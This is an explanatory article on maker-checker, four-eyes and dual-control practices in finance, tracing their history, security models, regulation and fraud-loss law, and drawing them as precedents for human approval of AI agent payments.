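# Maker-checker and four-eyes controls in finance as precedents for human approval of AI agent actions

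## How dual approval of a payment works

Under dual approval, one person (the maker) prepares a payment, and a different person (the checker) reviews it and either approves or rejects it. No money moves until the checker approves. Banks and corporate treasuries, the departments that manage a company's cash, use this control for wire transfers, changes to a supplier's bank details and other actions where mistakes are costly.

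Companies are beginning to let AI agents, software systems that choose and carry out actions by themselves, work with money and business systems. Whether the experience of finance supports having a human approve each consequential action an agent takes depends largely on what a second approval does in an ordinary payment and what the approver can see.

### One payment from start to finish

Suppose a manufacturer owes a supplier of machine parts $240,000 and will pay by wire. Many routine payments now use straight-through processing (STP), which takes them from entry to settlement without human involvement. This payment, however, requires human approval.

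Dual approval of a payment begins with the supplier record. The manufacturer's accounting system stores each supplier's name, address and bank account number, and every payment uses that entry. *Internal Routine and Controls*, a chapter of the manual for bank examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at US banks, says that two authorised people should act before anyone changes data in a bank's master files, which are records of this kind. At the manufacturer, the second person sees the old account number, the new one and the request that prompted the change, often an email, and can refuse the change. A careful reviewer will first make a callback, which means confirming the request through contact details obtained independently of it, such as a phone number in last year's contract. If she approves a false account number, no later comparison with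 the record will reveal the error.

The next step is the invoice match. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, federal agencies typically need three documents before they pay: a purchase order or contract showing that someone authorised the purchase, a receiving report showing that the goods arrived and were accepted, and an invoice showing that the supplier has claimed the money. GAO's *Title 7* (1995), a review of payments made without an invoice, also lists preventing duplicate and early payments among the essential controls. The manufacturer's accounts clerk sees quantities, prices and dates, and can hold the invoice if the company ordered 400 parts and received 380, but she has no particular reason to look at the bank account.

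The maker then checks the matched invoice and can stop the payment by declining to enter it. Otherwise, he picks the supplier in the payment software, types $240,000 and a date, and submits the payment. The software may also refuse the entry. The FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025), a set of procedures for examiners, lists possible restrictions, including dollar limits for each member of staff, permitted hours and permitted destination countries. If the software accepts the entry, the payment is pending, and the maker cannot complete it.

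A checker then reviews the payment. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024) describes Citi's arrangement for commercial customers, in which the software sends the transaction to a pool of checkers chosen in advance and one of them verifies it on a separate computer, tablet or phone. Kayhan, a fraud risk manager at the bank, recommends naming at least three approvers so that a holiday or an illness does not delay payments. The checker normally sees the payee, account number, amount and date, and she can reject the payment. Whether she also sees the invoice and purchase order depends on the company's setup. If she sees only the maker's entry, she can judge whether the payment looks odd but not whether the company owes the money.

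On Citi's platforms, the checker's approval also releases the payment to the bank. Other organisations make release a separate step. The FFIEC's *FedLine Booklet* (2003), from a council of US bank regulators, separates the staff permissions to create, verify and send a transfer. Federal agencies that pay through the government's Secure Payment System create, certify and submit payment schedules, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Payment Issue Resolution*. A person who releases payments in batches may see little more than a count and a total. They can hold the batch if the figures disagree, but they may not see the $240,000 payment individually because it is one line in the batch.

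The bank now compares the names in the instruction with the sanctions lists of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control and runs the payment through tools that look for fraud and unusual activity. If the tools raise an alert, a bank employee sees the payee, the destination and the customer's past payments, and can hold the transfer while she calls the customer. She has no purchase order, so she cannot know whether the parts arrived. Examiners also ask whether the bank keeps a current record of who may order transfers for each customer, and the FDIC considers it prudent to cap the amount each of those people may send.

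To settle the payment, the manufacturer's bank then instructs a Federal Reserve Bank, over the Fedwire Funds Service, to debit its account and credit the account of the supplier's bank. Nobody reviews the payment or can stop it at this stage. The Federal Reserve's *Commentary on Regulation J*, the rule that governs Fedwire, has a section on a Reserve Bank's reliance on a number to identify the beneficiary, so the account number deserves more of the checker's attention than the supplier's name.

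The last step is reconciliation, in which a third employee should compare the movements on the bank account with those expected from the company's ledger. *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (2017), from the US credit union regulator, the NCUA, gives initiator, approver and reconciler as an example of roles that a large credit union assigns to different people, though a small one may have to call on a board member to approve its wires. The reconciler cannot stop the $240,000 payment, which has already left the account, but she may stop the next one. If the supplier record was false from the start, she may find nothing wrong, because $240,000 was due and $240,000 went out. The company then learns of the loss when the real supplier asks for its money.

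### Terms that overlap

Banks and regulators use the terms for these controls loosely. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, uses "four-eyes principle" as a general term. Its core principles, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), list segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures under it. *Mitigation Strategy*, one US bank's advice to business customers, uses "dual control" for a system in which one user submits a transfer and another approves it, which Kayhan calls a maker-checker process. The distinctions matter because an arrangement can satisfy one of these terms but not another.

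In a maker-checker workflow, one person (the maker) enters a transaction, and software holds it until a second person (the checker) approves it. If the checker corrects a wrong digit in the account number and then approves the payment herself, nobody else has reviewed the new number. The checker has become the maker for that field, so a well-designed system would send the edited payment to someone else for approval.

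The four-eyes principle is the general rule that at least two people must review a consequential decision, whether or not software enforces it. According to the Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle*, the second person must be independent and competent, and the standard example is a loan that a second person reviews and signs. Suppose a manager approves the supplier's invoice by email, and a clerk then enters and sends the wire alone. Two people reviewed the decision to pay, but only the clerk saw the payment instruction, so no second person would notice if the clerk typed $2,400,000 by mistake.

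Under dual control, neither of two people can perform an act without the other, as with a vault that needs two keys. The FDIC also calls this joint custody and makes both people equally accountable. The Open Risk Manual reserves the term for acts that need both people present at the same moment, which would exclude most payment approvals. Dual control does not ensure review, since two employees could turn their keys together while one pays no attention to what the other takes out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology addresses this in its definition of *dual authorization*, which requires each of the two people to be capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorised procedure.

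Segregation of duties applies to jobs, while the other terms apply to single acts. It separates functions that together would let one person both commit and conceal a fraud. Columbia University's rule for staff, in *Learn about Internal Controls Best Practices*, is that no one person should initiate, approve, record and reconcile a transaction. It can be hard to judge whether duties are properly separated, as in a Coast Guard process described by the GAO. An accounting technician entered certified invoices into the Treasury's system, and a certifying officer then checked the number of invoices and the total amount before approving transmission. The officer might have certified some of those invoices himself. His check would catch a slip by the technician but not an invoice he had wrongly certified, because that invoice would be included in both sets of figures he compared.

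A joint signature rule requires two authorised people to sign an instruction, such as a cheque, before the bank acts on it. The two signatories often have equal status, and a third person may have prepared the document. If one signatory signs ten blank cheques before going on holiday, the other can fill them in and add the second signature. The bank will find both signatures on each cheque genuine, even though one person made all the decisions.

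Two-factor authentication differs from dual approval because both proofs come from the same person. An employee's password and a code from her phone give the bank confidence that she is who she claims to be, but both still pass if she has misread the invoice or means to steal. The NCUA therefore lists employee authentication and the division of duties as separate controls. Dual approval also fails if one employee holds two logins and acts as both maker and checker, so the FDIC has examiners confirm that nobody authorised to send wires has more than one set of credentials.

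### What a second approval is for

A company may want a second approval for four different reasons, and an approval that serves one of them can be useless for another.

The most familiar purpose of dual approval is catching errors. Kayhan mentions mistyped account numbers and amounts, and departures from the company's own procedure. To catch these, the checker has to actually look at the entry and have something to compare it with.

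Dual approval works partly by deterrence, since an employee who knows that a colleague will see the payment may never attempt the theft. The FDIC advises examiners that the possibility of fraud "diminishes significantly" when two or more people process a transaction, but gives no figures. The limits of dual approval are better understood. The GAO accepts in its *Federal Internal Control Standards* that segregation of duties cannot absolutely prevent fraud, because two employees may collude. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (2025) also warns against relying on any single control.

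Outsiders attack by deceiving an employee or stealing a password. Kayhan argues that a second approver helps against a stolen password because the thief can create a payment but cannot withdraw the money. This holds only while the checker's own login is safe. If an outsider deceives the maker, the checker must notice what the maker missed, and she is unlikely to if she relies on the same forged email.

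The remaining purpose is to assign responsibility. A 1998 framework from the BIS says that requiring approval above certain limits makes sure the right level of management knows of the transaction and "helps to establish accountability". The US government builds this idea into its payment roles. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Certifying Officer Training*, the data entry operator, who acts as maker, may be a contractor, but the certifying officer must be a government employee. GAO's *Payment Processing*, on electronic billing for transport, holds that certifying officers remain responsible when systems are automated and must know those systems well enough to rely on them.

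Even an inattentive checker can provide accountability, because an auditor can see from her name in the log whom to question. But her name isn't evidence that she read the payment details. A company that counts approvals may therefore know who is accountable for its errors while catching very few of them.

### Payments that nobody can recall

The FDIC distinguishes preventive controls, which deter an unwanted event, from detective controls, which identify weaknesses and help correct them. Approval before release is a preventive control, and reconciliation is a detective one. How much approval adds to reconciliation depends on whether the company can undo the payment.

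Prior approval is most valuable when a mistaken payment would be hard to recover, and wire transfers are among the hardest payments to recover. Suppose the maker sends the $240,000 to the wrong account and the reconciler finds the mistake the next morning. A checker who caught it beforehand would have saved the company $150,000 if only $90,000 can be recovered, but just a day's inconvenience if the transfer can be reversed. The Federal Reserve describes Fedwire transfers as "immediate, final, and irrevocable once processed", and the Richmond Fed says the same finality applies to FedNow, the central bank's instant payment service. After settlement, the sender has to ask for the money back, as Citibank did after its mistaken payment to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon.

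Waiting for approval can cause harm. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, which reproduces a US government security control, includes a caution about cases where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. Few supplier payments are that urgent. A bank has a stronger case for acting first and reviewing afterwards when it needs to freeze an account during a fraud.

### The agent as maker

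An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions with tools such as email, databases or a payment platform. It works out many of its steps as it goes, whereas ordinary payment software follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. An approval gate is a point where an agent's proposed action waits for a human's approval.

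The payment roles carry over fairly directly to AI agents. An agent that reads the supplier's invoice, matches it with the purchase order and drafts the $240,000 transfer is the maker. The employee who reviews the draft is the checker. The software that holds the bank credentials releases the payment once it has a recorded approval. If the agent itself holds credentials that can send money, it can pay without approval. The FDIC's rule that administrators who set up users should be unable to make transfers suggests that agents should similarly be unable to change the approval limits or choose who approves their requests.

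When an agent is the maker and one employee approves the payment, the process has the form of maker-checker but does not meet the four-eyes principle, because only one human has looked at the payment. The control is weaker still if that employee also told the agent to pay, since she may catch the agent's mistakes but nobody else is in a position to catch her own.

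## From shared vault keys to electronic approval screens

For most of its history, dual control depended on physical objects. Opening a chest required several people with different keys, and completing a document required several people's signatures. Payment software now checks which user is logged in instead. Software made the rule much easier to enforce, but it also removed some of what had made the second person look at the transaction.

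### Chests with several locks

A detailed early description of shared keys comes from *The Dialogue concerning the Exchequer*, which Richard, a senior official at the English royal treasury, wrote in the late twelfth century. Each money chest had two different locks. Two knights carried the keys on behalf of officials called chamberlains, so neither could open the chest without the other. Once the locks were closed, the treasurer's seal went on an immovable strap around the chest. The two knights could still have opened the chest together, but the broken seal would have revealed that they had done so.

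The Exchequer similarly protected the royal seal, which authenticated its orders. The treasurer kept it in a box that the chancellor had sealed, so the treasurer could not use the royal seal without breaking the chancellor's seal.

Spain used chests with three locks. *Organización y funcionamiento administrativo y contable de la Real Hacienda de Indias* (Donoso Anes, 2008), a study of the Spanish colonial treasury, gives an early example from a royal letter of 1300 about the University of Salamanca. The letter ordered that certain church revenues go into a chest with three keys. The dean held one for the bishop and chapter, the university's rectors held another, and officials called conservators held the third for the town council. Because the keyholders answered to different institutions, no single superior could order all three to open the chest.

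The Spanish crown brought these chests into its American treasuries after some treasurers, who at first had sole responsibility for the funds, kept part of the money for themselves. An instruction of 1525 prohibited withdrawals unless all the royal officials were present, but it did not mention deposits. In 1528 the crown ordered a strong wooden chest with three keys, one for each official. The officials had to weigh and count the precious metal together before putting it in. They also signed each entry in a common book, which stayed in the chest and had numbered pages so that a missing page would be noticed. Viceroys and governors could not hold keys, so they could not use their rank to bypass the control.

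The officials often ignored these rules. Judges in Mexico asked the crown whether one official could record revenue alone with written authority from the others, and the crown told them to follow the instructions. If the crown had allowed this, one official would have done the work while all three remained formally responsible.

There is little early evidence of how well the chests worked. Donoso Anes relies mainly on laws and instructions, which are better evidence of what officials were required to do than of what they did, and Richard was describing his own department. It is even harder to establish when private banks began dividing keys among their staff, or how strictly they did so.

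Joint custody of a bank vault follows the same design, though two employees may each know part of a combination instead of holding keys. Time locks, which American makers sold to banks from the 1870s, add a clock that keeps the door shut until a set hour. Robbers who force both employees to give up the combination at night still can't open the vault. The clock also stops the two employees from opening it together at night, which a second key can't prevent.

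### Signatures and separate records

A lock protects stored money, but a treasury also needs a way to authorize payments. At the Exchequer, a writ ordering a payment had to name two witnesses, normally the official who presided and the constable. A countersignature on a cheque or banknote is a similar control, because the document is incomplete until the second person signs. However, nothing physically stops someone from presenting a cheque with one signature, so the control works only if the bank clerk notices that the other is missing and refuses to pay.

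Paper forms kept a transaction and its approvals together. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) describes a voucher that a clerk prepares, a supervisor approves and a second clerk uses to issue a cheque. The voucher has spaces for the amount, the account and each person's signature, so whoever receives it can see what has already happened. If the supervisor's signature is missing, the second clerk should refuse to issue the cheque. Sandhu notes that this depends on employees' vigilance, with audits to find violations afterwards.

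Treasuries also separated the people who handled money from those who recorded it. At the Exchequer, four tellers counted the coins and the chamberlains' knights weighed them, while the treasurer's clerk wrote down the amount, who had paid it and why. If a container seemed short, the staff had to tip the coins back into the heap and count again instead of just correcting the figure. In the larger Spanish American treasuries, according to *Real Hacienda*, an encyclopedia entry on the colonial treasury, the treasurer collected taxes and handled the coin. The accountant entered and certified every transaction and held one of the three keys.

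Banks make the same division between tellers and bookkeepers. A teller can pocket $500 from a customer's deposit without anyone's approval, so the division of duties does not prevent the theft. But if the bookkeeper has a record of the deposit, the teller cannot change the ledger to match the cash left in the drawer, and the next count will show a shortage unless the bookkeeper helps hide it.

Keeping several copies of a record gives less protection than it appears to. The treasurer dictated the Exchequer's main account roll to his scribe. A second scribe sat beside the first and copied the roll while a clerk watched for differences, and a third copied it from a raised seat behind. Richard admits that the third scribe sometimes made mistakes because he sat so far away, but says these were easy to correct by comparing the three rolls. If the treasurer dictated the wrong figure, however, all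 three rolls would contain it.

The Exchequer had a separate remedy for the treasurer's errors. The chancellor shared responsibility for nearly everything on the roll, and he or his clerk could tell the treasurer that an entry was wrong. If the treasurer refused to change it, the chancellor could take the dispute to the barons. A junior employee checking her manager's payment may not have the chancellor's standing to object or anywhere to take an objection.

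### Test keys and retyped cards

A telegram carried no signature, so a bank that received a telegraphed instruction to pay $240,000 needed another way to tell that it came from the bank named in the message. Banks used test keys for this, which were numbers the sender calculated from the payment details using secret tables.

Suppose two banks have exchanged tables that assign 31 to today's date, 12 to US dollars, 46 to $200,000 and 7 to $40,000. To send $240,000, a clerk adds these values and puts the total, 96, in the telegram. A clerk at the receiving bank does the same sum from his own copy of the tables and pays only if he also gets 96. Anyone without the tables would have to guess the number. Banks later used the same method for telex, a network of teleprinters.

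The test-key sum in this example does not include the payee, so someone could change the name in the telegram without having to change the number. The number also shows only that the sender had the tables, not that two people had agreed to the payment. To stop an employee from sending money alone, the bank had to keep the tables away from the person who operated the telegraph or telex machine. Banks had good reason to keep their test-key procedures secret, and there is little public evidence of how consistently they separated the two jobs.

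Punched cards brought a different kind of second check. An operator read a source document, such as an invoice, and typed its contents on a machine that punched holes in a card. A second operator retyped the record on a machine called a verifier, which compared her keystrokes with the holes. If everything matched, the verifier cut a notch in the edge of the card. An operator had to replace any card that was wrong.

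To get the card notched, the second operator had to retype the entry from the document rather than glance at the card, and the machine detected any differences. Researchers have since tested whether this works better than visual checking. But the second operator was not approving the payment. If the invoice charged for 400 parts when only 380 had arrived, both operators would type 400 and the card would pass. Both could also misread the same badly written digit.

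### Separation of privilege

By the 1970s many people could share one computer, and a rule about who could do what depended on the software that enforced it. Saltzer and Schroeder reported in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that a determined user could get at any of the information stored in many of the most widely used commercial systems. An accounting program on such a computer could require a second approval, but a skilled employee could bypass the program and change the file directly. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples of rules someone might want included a file that could be changed only if two users agreed. Only a few of the most advanced systems even tried to let users create such rules.

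Their paper sets out eight design principles for protecting information. One of them, separation of privilege, is the idea behind the chest with two locks. Where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than one that needs only one. They credit the computer scientist Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applied to computers. Once the mechanism is locked, its owner can give the keys to different people, organisations or programs, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what it protects. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

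Separation of privilege is broader than the four-eyes principle. It applies whenever a computer must confirm two or more conditions before allowing access, so both keys can belong to programs. Like dual control, it does not require either keyholder to review anything. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access and that creates an opportunity for human judgment. A payment approval is supposed to be both a second key and a prescript, but software can enforce only the requirement for a second key.

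### Clark and Wilson's model

In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper that applied commercial practice directly to computer security. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their complaint that earlier research had favoured confidentiality, which the defence establishment needed, over integrity, which businesses needed. For example, a business may let a clerk read every supplier's account number, but it is at risk if she changes one.

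Clark and Wilson built their policy on well-formed transactions, separation of duty and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction is a change that a user can make only through a program that someone has certified to keep the data valid. If the manufacturer pays its supplier $240,000, the program must reduce both the company's cash and what it owes by that amount. The clerk cannot change only one of these figures.

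Let V(s) mean that the books are valid in state s, and let T be a certified program. Certification means that if V(s) is true, then V(T(s)) is true. If the books are valid at the start and every change goes through a certified program, they remain valid after any number of transactions.

An accounting program's books will balance even if the supplier does not exist, because the computer cannot detect whether any goods arrived. Clark and Wilson used separation of duty to keep the records consistent with the outside world. In their purchasing example, different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment, so no employee can invent a supplier and pay it without accomplices.

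To enforce this, the computer keeps a list of which users may run which programs on which data. A person has to check that the list keeps incompatible duties apart, since the computer cannot identify dangerous combinations. Whoever certifies a program and its entries on the list is not allowed to run that program. The audit trail records enough to reconstruct each transaction later.

The paper led to a workshop in October 1987. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* covers a second one in January 1989, where Clark and Wilson presented a revised model. Their original model fixed each person's duties in advance, which is awkward for a small office where staff cover for each other. If Tom could prepare vouchers, he could never issue cheques, even for vouchers that other people had prepared. Sandhu wanted to let Tom do both jobs, but never on the same voucher. Clark and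 Wilson thought this would be very difficult to achieve and should be optional at most.

Sandhu's solution stores each voucher's history in its own record. The record starts with three steps: a clerk prepares the voucher, a supervisor approves it and a clerk issues the cheque. When Tom prepares the voucher, his name replaces "clerk" in the first step, and when Dick approves it, his name replaces "supervisor" in the second. If Tom then tries to issue the cheque, the software rejects him because his name is already on the record, but it will accept Harry. A supervisor can fill in for an absent clerk, but the same rule prevents him from approving a voucher he prepared.

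Another of Sandhu's proposals shows how convenience can weaken the control. Suppose a supervisor prepares a voucher because the clerks are at lunch, and no other supervisor is available to approve it. Sandhu would let a returning clerk take responsibility for the first step without retyping anything, so that the same supervisor can approve the voucher. If the clerk agrees without reading it carefully, the record will list two people although the supervisor made every decision.

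Sandhu also considered programs that make the decisions themselves, for example by confirming that a supplier has delivered. Sandhu wanted separate programs to prepare, approve and issue a payment, although some people argued that one program could do all three as long as its programmer did not operate it. Sandhu also wanted no programmer to be able to change all three programs, because that person could then control a payment from start to finish, which the old rules had prevented any one clerk from doing.

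### When the second key became a click

SWIFT, a messaging network owned by its member banks, began carrying payment instructions in 1977. It replaced free-form telex messages with standard fields. Software at the banks calculated an authentication code from each message's text, so the code would no longer match if someone changed the payee. Like a test key, the code helped the receiving bank decide whether to trust the message but could not show whether anyone at the sending bank had reviewed it.

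The second review took place in the sending bank's own software. Core banking systems, which hold customers' accounts and process their transactions, came to include queues where a payment waits until a second user approves it. The first of these queues is hard to date because banks and their suppliers developed them privately. As late as 1990, Sandhu wrote that general-purpose databases and operating systems offered very little support for separating duties, so developers had to build the controls from scratch for each application.

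An approval queue compares user names to prevent one person from acting alone. If the maker tries to approve her own payment, the software blocks the approval. This is an improvement over paper vouchers, which a tired or friendly clerk might accept with a signature missing. The software applies the rule to every payment, and the checker can be in another city.

But a user name is easier to borrow than a key. When a Spanish official lent his key to a colleague, he could not open the chest himself until he got it back. A checker who shares her password can go on using it, and if someone steals it she may not notice. Similarly, Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a thief who breaks into a locked filing cabinet leaves damage the owner will see, while a clever intruder in a computer may be able to undo the damage and alter the record of what happened.

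The approvers no longer have to be in the same place either. The Spanish officials stood around the chest while they weighed the silver, and each could see the metal and what the others were doing. A checker who approves a payment from home sees only what the maker typed, and cannot tell whether the maker was confused or following instructions from someone on the phone.

Approving a payment also takes much less work than verifying a card. The second card operator had to retype the whole record, whereas the checker receives a completed form and can click "approve" without reading it. Some payment systems keep part of the older method by hiding the amount and asking the checker to enter it. Entering the figure from the invoice can expose a maker who typed $2,400,000, but copying it from the maker's email may not.

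A checker using an electronic approval screen may no longer see the invoice. Sandhu observed that a paper form carries its history with it, while a computer usually stores a record and its audit trail separately. His design restores the names of the people who handled the voucher, but not the evidence that the company owes the money. A company can attach the invoice and delivery record to the payment screen, but the checker still has to open them.

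## Where a second approval is compulsory and who bears the loss without it

Payment software can hold a wire until a second person approves it, but someone has to turn that setting on. People may call dual approval mandatory because a law requires it, because the public authority that supervises banks expects to find it during examinations, or because a payment network requires it of its members. Very often, though, a bank only offers dual approval to its customers, who can decline it.

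None of the best-known rules would require the manufacturer in the earlier example to have a second employee approve its $240,000 wire, unless the company connects directly to the Swift network. The company may still have good reason to require a second approval, because US law can make it bear the loss when a thief sends a wire in its name.

### Laws on bank directors and company accounts

Bankers often use the term "four-eyes principle" for a European Union rule about who runs a bank. Under Article 13 of the Capital Requirements Directive (2013), national authorities may license a bank only if at least two people effectively direct its business. The article does not require both directors, or any second employee, to approve a particular loan or payment, so a bank would still comply if each director signed alone for half of the business.

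In the United States, companies often attribute their approval rules to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the management of a listed company to report each year on whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also give an opinion on this. The section does not require a second person to approve any particular transaction, so management chooses the controls.

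That choice can still bind the company's staff. Suppose the manufacturer is listed, and its management tells the auditor that it relies on a second approval for every wire over $100,000. The auditor may pick 25 of those wires and ask for evidence that each was approved, and any missing evidence will count against the company. Management could have relied instead on a daily reconciliation by someone who cannot send wires, provided this would catch a serious error in time. So when an employee is told that Sarbanes-Oxley requires her approval, the requirement usually comes from her own company's decision.

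Section 404 is also mainly about accurate accounts. If a thief takes $240,000 and the company records the loss correctly, the accounts are still accurate. The rules under the section cover unauthorised use of a company's assets, but only where the effect on its financial statements could be material. For a large manufacturer, $240,000 may be far too small to be material.

### What bank supervisors expect

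The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force of their own. Its 1998 internal control framework, published by the BIS, is for supervisors to use in judging banks. The Reserve Bank of India reproduces the relevant principles. Principle 5 calls for "a system of approvals and authorisations" and verification and reconciliation. Under Principle 6, a bank should segregate duties and avoid giving anyone conflicting responsibilities.

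A bank that let one employee enter, approve and reconcile its wires would clearly fall short of these principles. They do not specify whether a particular $240,000 wire needs a second person, because the Committee made their application depend on the nature, complexity and risks of each bank's business. The current core principle on the subject, which Better Regulation's *Principle 26* (2024) reproduces, likewise requires supervisors to determine whether banks have adequate control frameworks.

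National authorities can make these principles more binding without making them much more specific. Under the Central Bank of the UAE's *Article 6* (2018), a bank "must" have appropriate segregation of duties and dual control, but it does not list which acts need two people. European guidelines in Better Regulation's *Internal control framework* (2022) tell supervisors to assess whether a bank has adequate segregation of duties "where necessary". The FDIC's procedures for wire transfers are more detailed, but they are also written for examiners.

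### Two votes on a German loan

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, is much more specific about lending. Its circular *Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement* (2026), known as MaRisk, explains what BaFin expects of banks under the organisational duties in the German Banking Act. It applies to banks that the European Central Bank does not supervise directly, which excludes the country's largest. The current version took effect on 30 June 2026, and banks have until 1 January 2027 to meet any additional requirements. BaFin told the banking associations in a cover letter that it had removed detail to give banks more discretion, without generally lowering the standard.

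A lending decision that carries significant risk needs two votes in favour, one from the front office, which brings in the business, and one from the back office. The two departments must answer to different members of the bank's management.

Suppose a regional bank is considering a €3 million loan to a maker of machine parts. The adviser who knows the company votes for the loan and writes down her reasons. An analyst in the back office casts the second vote. He must at least check that her reasoning holds up and that the amount and form of the loan are defensible, but he does not have to repeat her work. Unlike many people who check payments, he must also have access to all the important loan documents.

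If the back-office analyst votes no, the bank must refuse the loan or send it to a higher level. Where a committee decides, BaFin requires voting rules that prevent the front office from outvoting the back office. BaFin also expects a transition period when an employee moves from the front office to the back office, because she might otherwise review loans she had promoted.

The requirement for two votes applies to new loans and also to increasing or extending a loan, exceeding a limit, deferring repayments and changing the collateral, which all count as lending decisions. Resetting the interest rate at the end of a fixed period generally does not. Paying out an approved loan does not need two votes either, but the bank must first check that the borrower has met the conditions in the contract. BaFin accepts an ordinary four-eyes check for this.

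There are large exceptions:

- Each bank decides which of its lending carries too little risk to need a second vote. BaFin expects this to include standardised retail lending.
- One vote is usually enough when another institution has initiated the loan, as when a customer's own bank arranges a loan from a public development bank.
- A loan to rescue a struggling borrower needs only the back office's vote.
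- A very small bank, with average total assets of no more than €1 billion over four years, can do without the two votes if its top managers process and decide risky loans themselves.

A managing director may also approve a loan alone, up to a personal limit. The bank must still collect both votes if the risk calls for them, but the director can decide against them. The bank must then highlight the decision in its risk report, so the director cannot easily hide it.

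For trading, BaFin applies the two-vote rule to the limit on the bank's exposure to each trading partner. The back office votes on that limit, and a trader can then deal within it without getting a colleague's vote each time. Separate staff settle and check the trades.

### Separate roles on the Swift network

Swift can impose duties on its users by contract. Its Customer Security Controls Framework contains mandatory controls, which all users must implement, and advisory controls, which Swift recommends. The security consultancy Elevate Consult counts 26 mandatory and 6 advisory controls in the 2026 version, compared with 25 and 7 in the previous one.

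Open Security Architecture's *SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework v2024* lists Control 5.1, on who may do what in a user's systems, as mandatory. According to the security firm usd, the 2026 version extends the control to the connecting software that some institutions use. SECURITM, a compliance website, reproduces the 2022 wording, which lists roles that one person may not hold together, including submitting and approving a transaction. A clerk who enters payment messages should therefore not also have the right to approve them.

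On its face, this wording separates the two roles but does not specify which payments a person must approve. The explicit four-eyes requirement covers at least changes to access rights and security settings on the messaging systems. Swift has good reason to be stricter about these changes, because an employee who could give herself the approver's role could bypass the separation for every later payment.

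These duties apply to the institution that uses Swift. If the manufacturer sends its wire through its bank's website, the bank has to meet Swift's controls on its own systems, but the manufacturer can still let one employee make the payment alone.

### Who pays for a fraudulent wire

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states enact, governs wires between businesses and their banks. A separate federal statute covers consumers. Writing for the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), Wollman explained that the drafters wrote Article 4A in 1989, when business wires already exceeded a trillion dollars a day but no comprehensive body of law governed them.

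If a thief sends a wire in a customer's name, the bank normally bears the loss. It can shift the loss to the customer if all of these conditions hold:

- The bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure for confirming that orders come from the customer.
- The procedure is "commercially reasonable".
- The bank accepted the order in good faith, and followed both the procedure and any written instructions from the customer.

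A court decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes; the size, type and frequency of its usual payments; the alternatives the bank offered; and what similar banks and customers use. The procedure does not have to be the best available. If the customer refused a reasonable procedure and agreed in writing to be bound by orders sent under a weaker one, the bank can rely on having offered the reasonable one.

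Section 4A-203 gives the customer one further defence. The bank bears the loss if the customer proves that the thief got in neither through anyone the customer had entrusted with payments nor through systems or information under the customer's control. A break-in at the bank itself might qualify.

The table applies these rules to a $240,000 wire that the manufacturer did not authorise, leaving that last defence aside.

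| Situation | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The bank and the manufacturer never agreed on a security procedure | Bank |
| They agreed on a weak procedure, and the bank offered nothing better | Bank |
| The manufacturer refused dual control in writing, and dual control was reasonable for it | Manufacturer |
| The manufacturer used dual control, but the thief stole both logins | Manufacturer |
| The manufacturer used dual control, but the bank sent the wire after one approval | Bank |

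Dual control therefore makes theft less likely, but a customer that adopts it does not pass the remaining risk to its bank. Security procedures also do not affect who bears the loss if a forged email persuades the manufacturer's authorised clerk to send the wire, because the company has then authorised the payment, even though the clerk was wrong about who would receive it.

### Choice Escrow's refusal

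Choice Escrow was a Missouri company that held buyers' money during property sales and wired it to sellers at closing. It opened an account at BancorpSouth in 2009 and authorised two employees to send wires online. Each had her own password, and the bank's software checked that she was using a recognised computer. BancorpSouth also offered daily limits and dual control, which required a second user with a separate login to approve each wire. Choice declined both and signed a waiver acknowledging the risk of single control.

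In November 2009, Jim Payne of Choice forwarded BancorpSouth, the company's bank, a warning about criminals using viruses to steal passwords and send money abroad. He asked whether the bank could limit foreign wires and what Choice's liability would be for fraudulent ones. Ashley Kester of BancorpSouth replied that the bank could not block only foreign wires and that "the solution is dual control". Payne again refused dual control, explaining that a colleague was often alone in the office and that it would be "really tough unless we all shared pass words".

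A virus then infected a Choice employee's computer. On 17 March 2010 a thief used her password, imitated her computer and ordered a $440,000 wire to Cyprus. The bank sent it, and efforts to recover the money failed. Choice sued, but the trial court ruled for the bank without a trial. The Eighth Circuit upheld that ruling on the loss in June 2014.

Choice argued that a reasonable procedure required someone at the bank to review each wire for anything odd. Wollman rejected this. Article 4A does not mention such a review, and a bank executive had testified that it would be impracticable for the tens of thousands of wires the bank handled.

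The court measured the bank's procedures mainly against 2005 guidance from the FFIEC, which the parties agreed set the applicable standards. Supervisory guidance therefore helped determine who bore a private loss. It recommended at least two-factor authentication, and BancorpSouth complied. But thieves had since learned to imitate a customer's computer, and Wollman accepted that two factors may no longer have been enough by 2010. The bank's offer of dual control made up for this weakness, so the control Choice had refused became an important part of the bank's defence.

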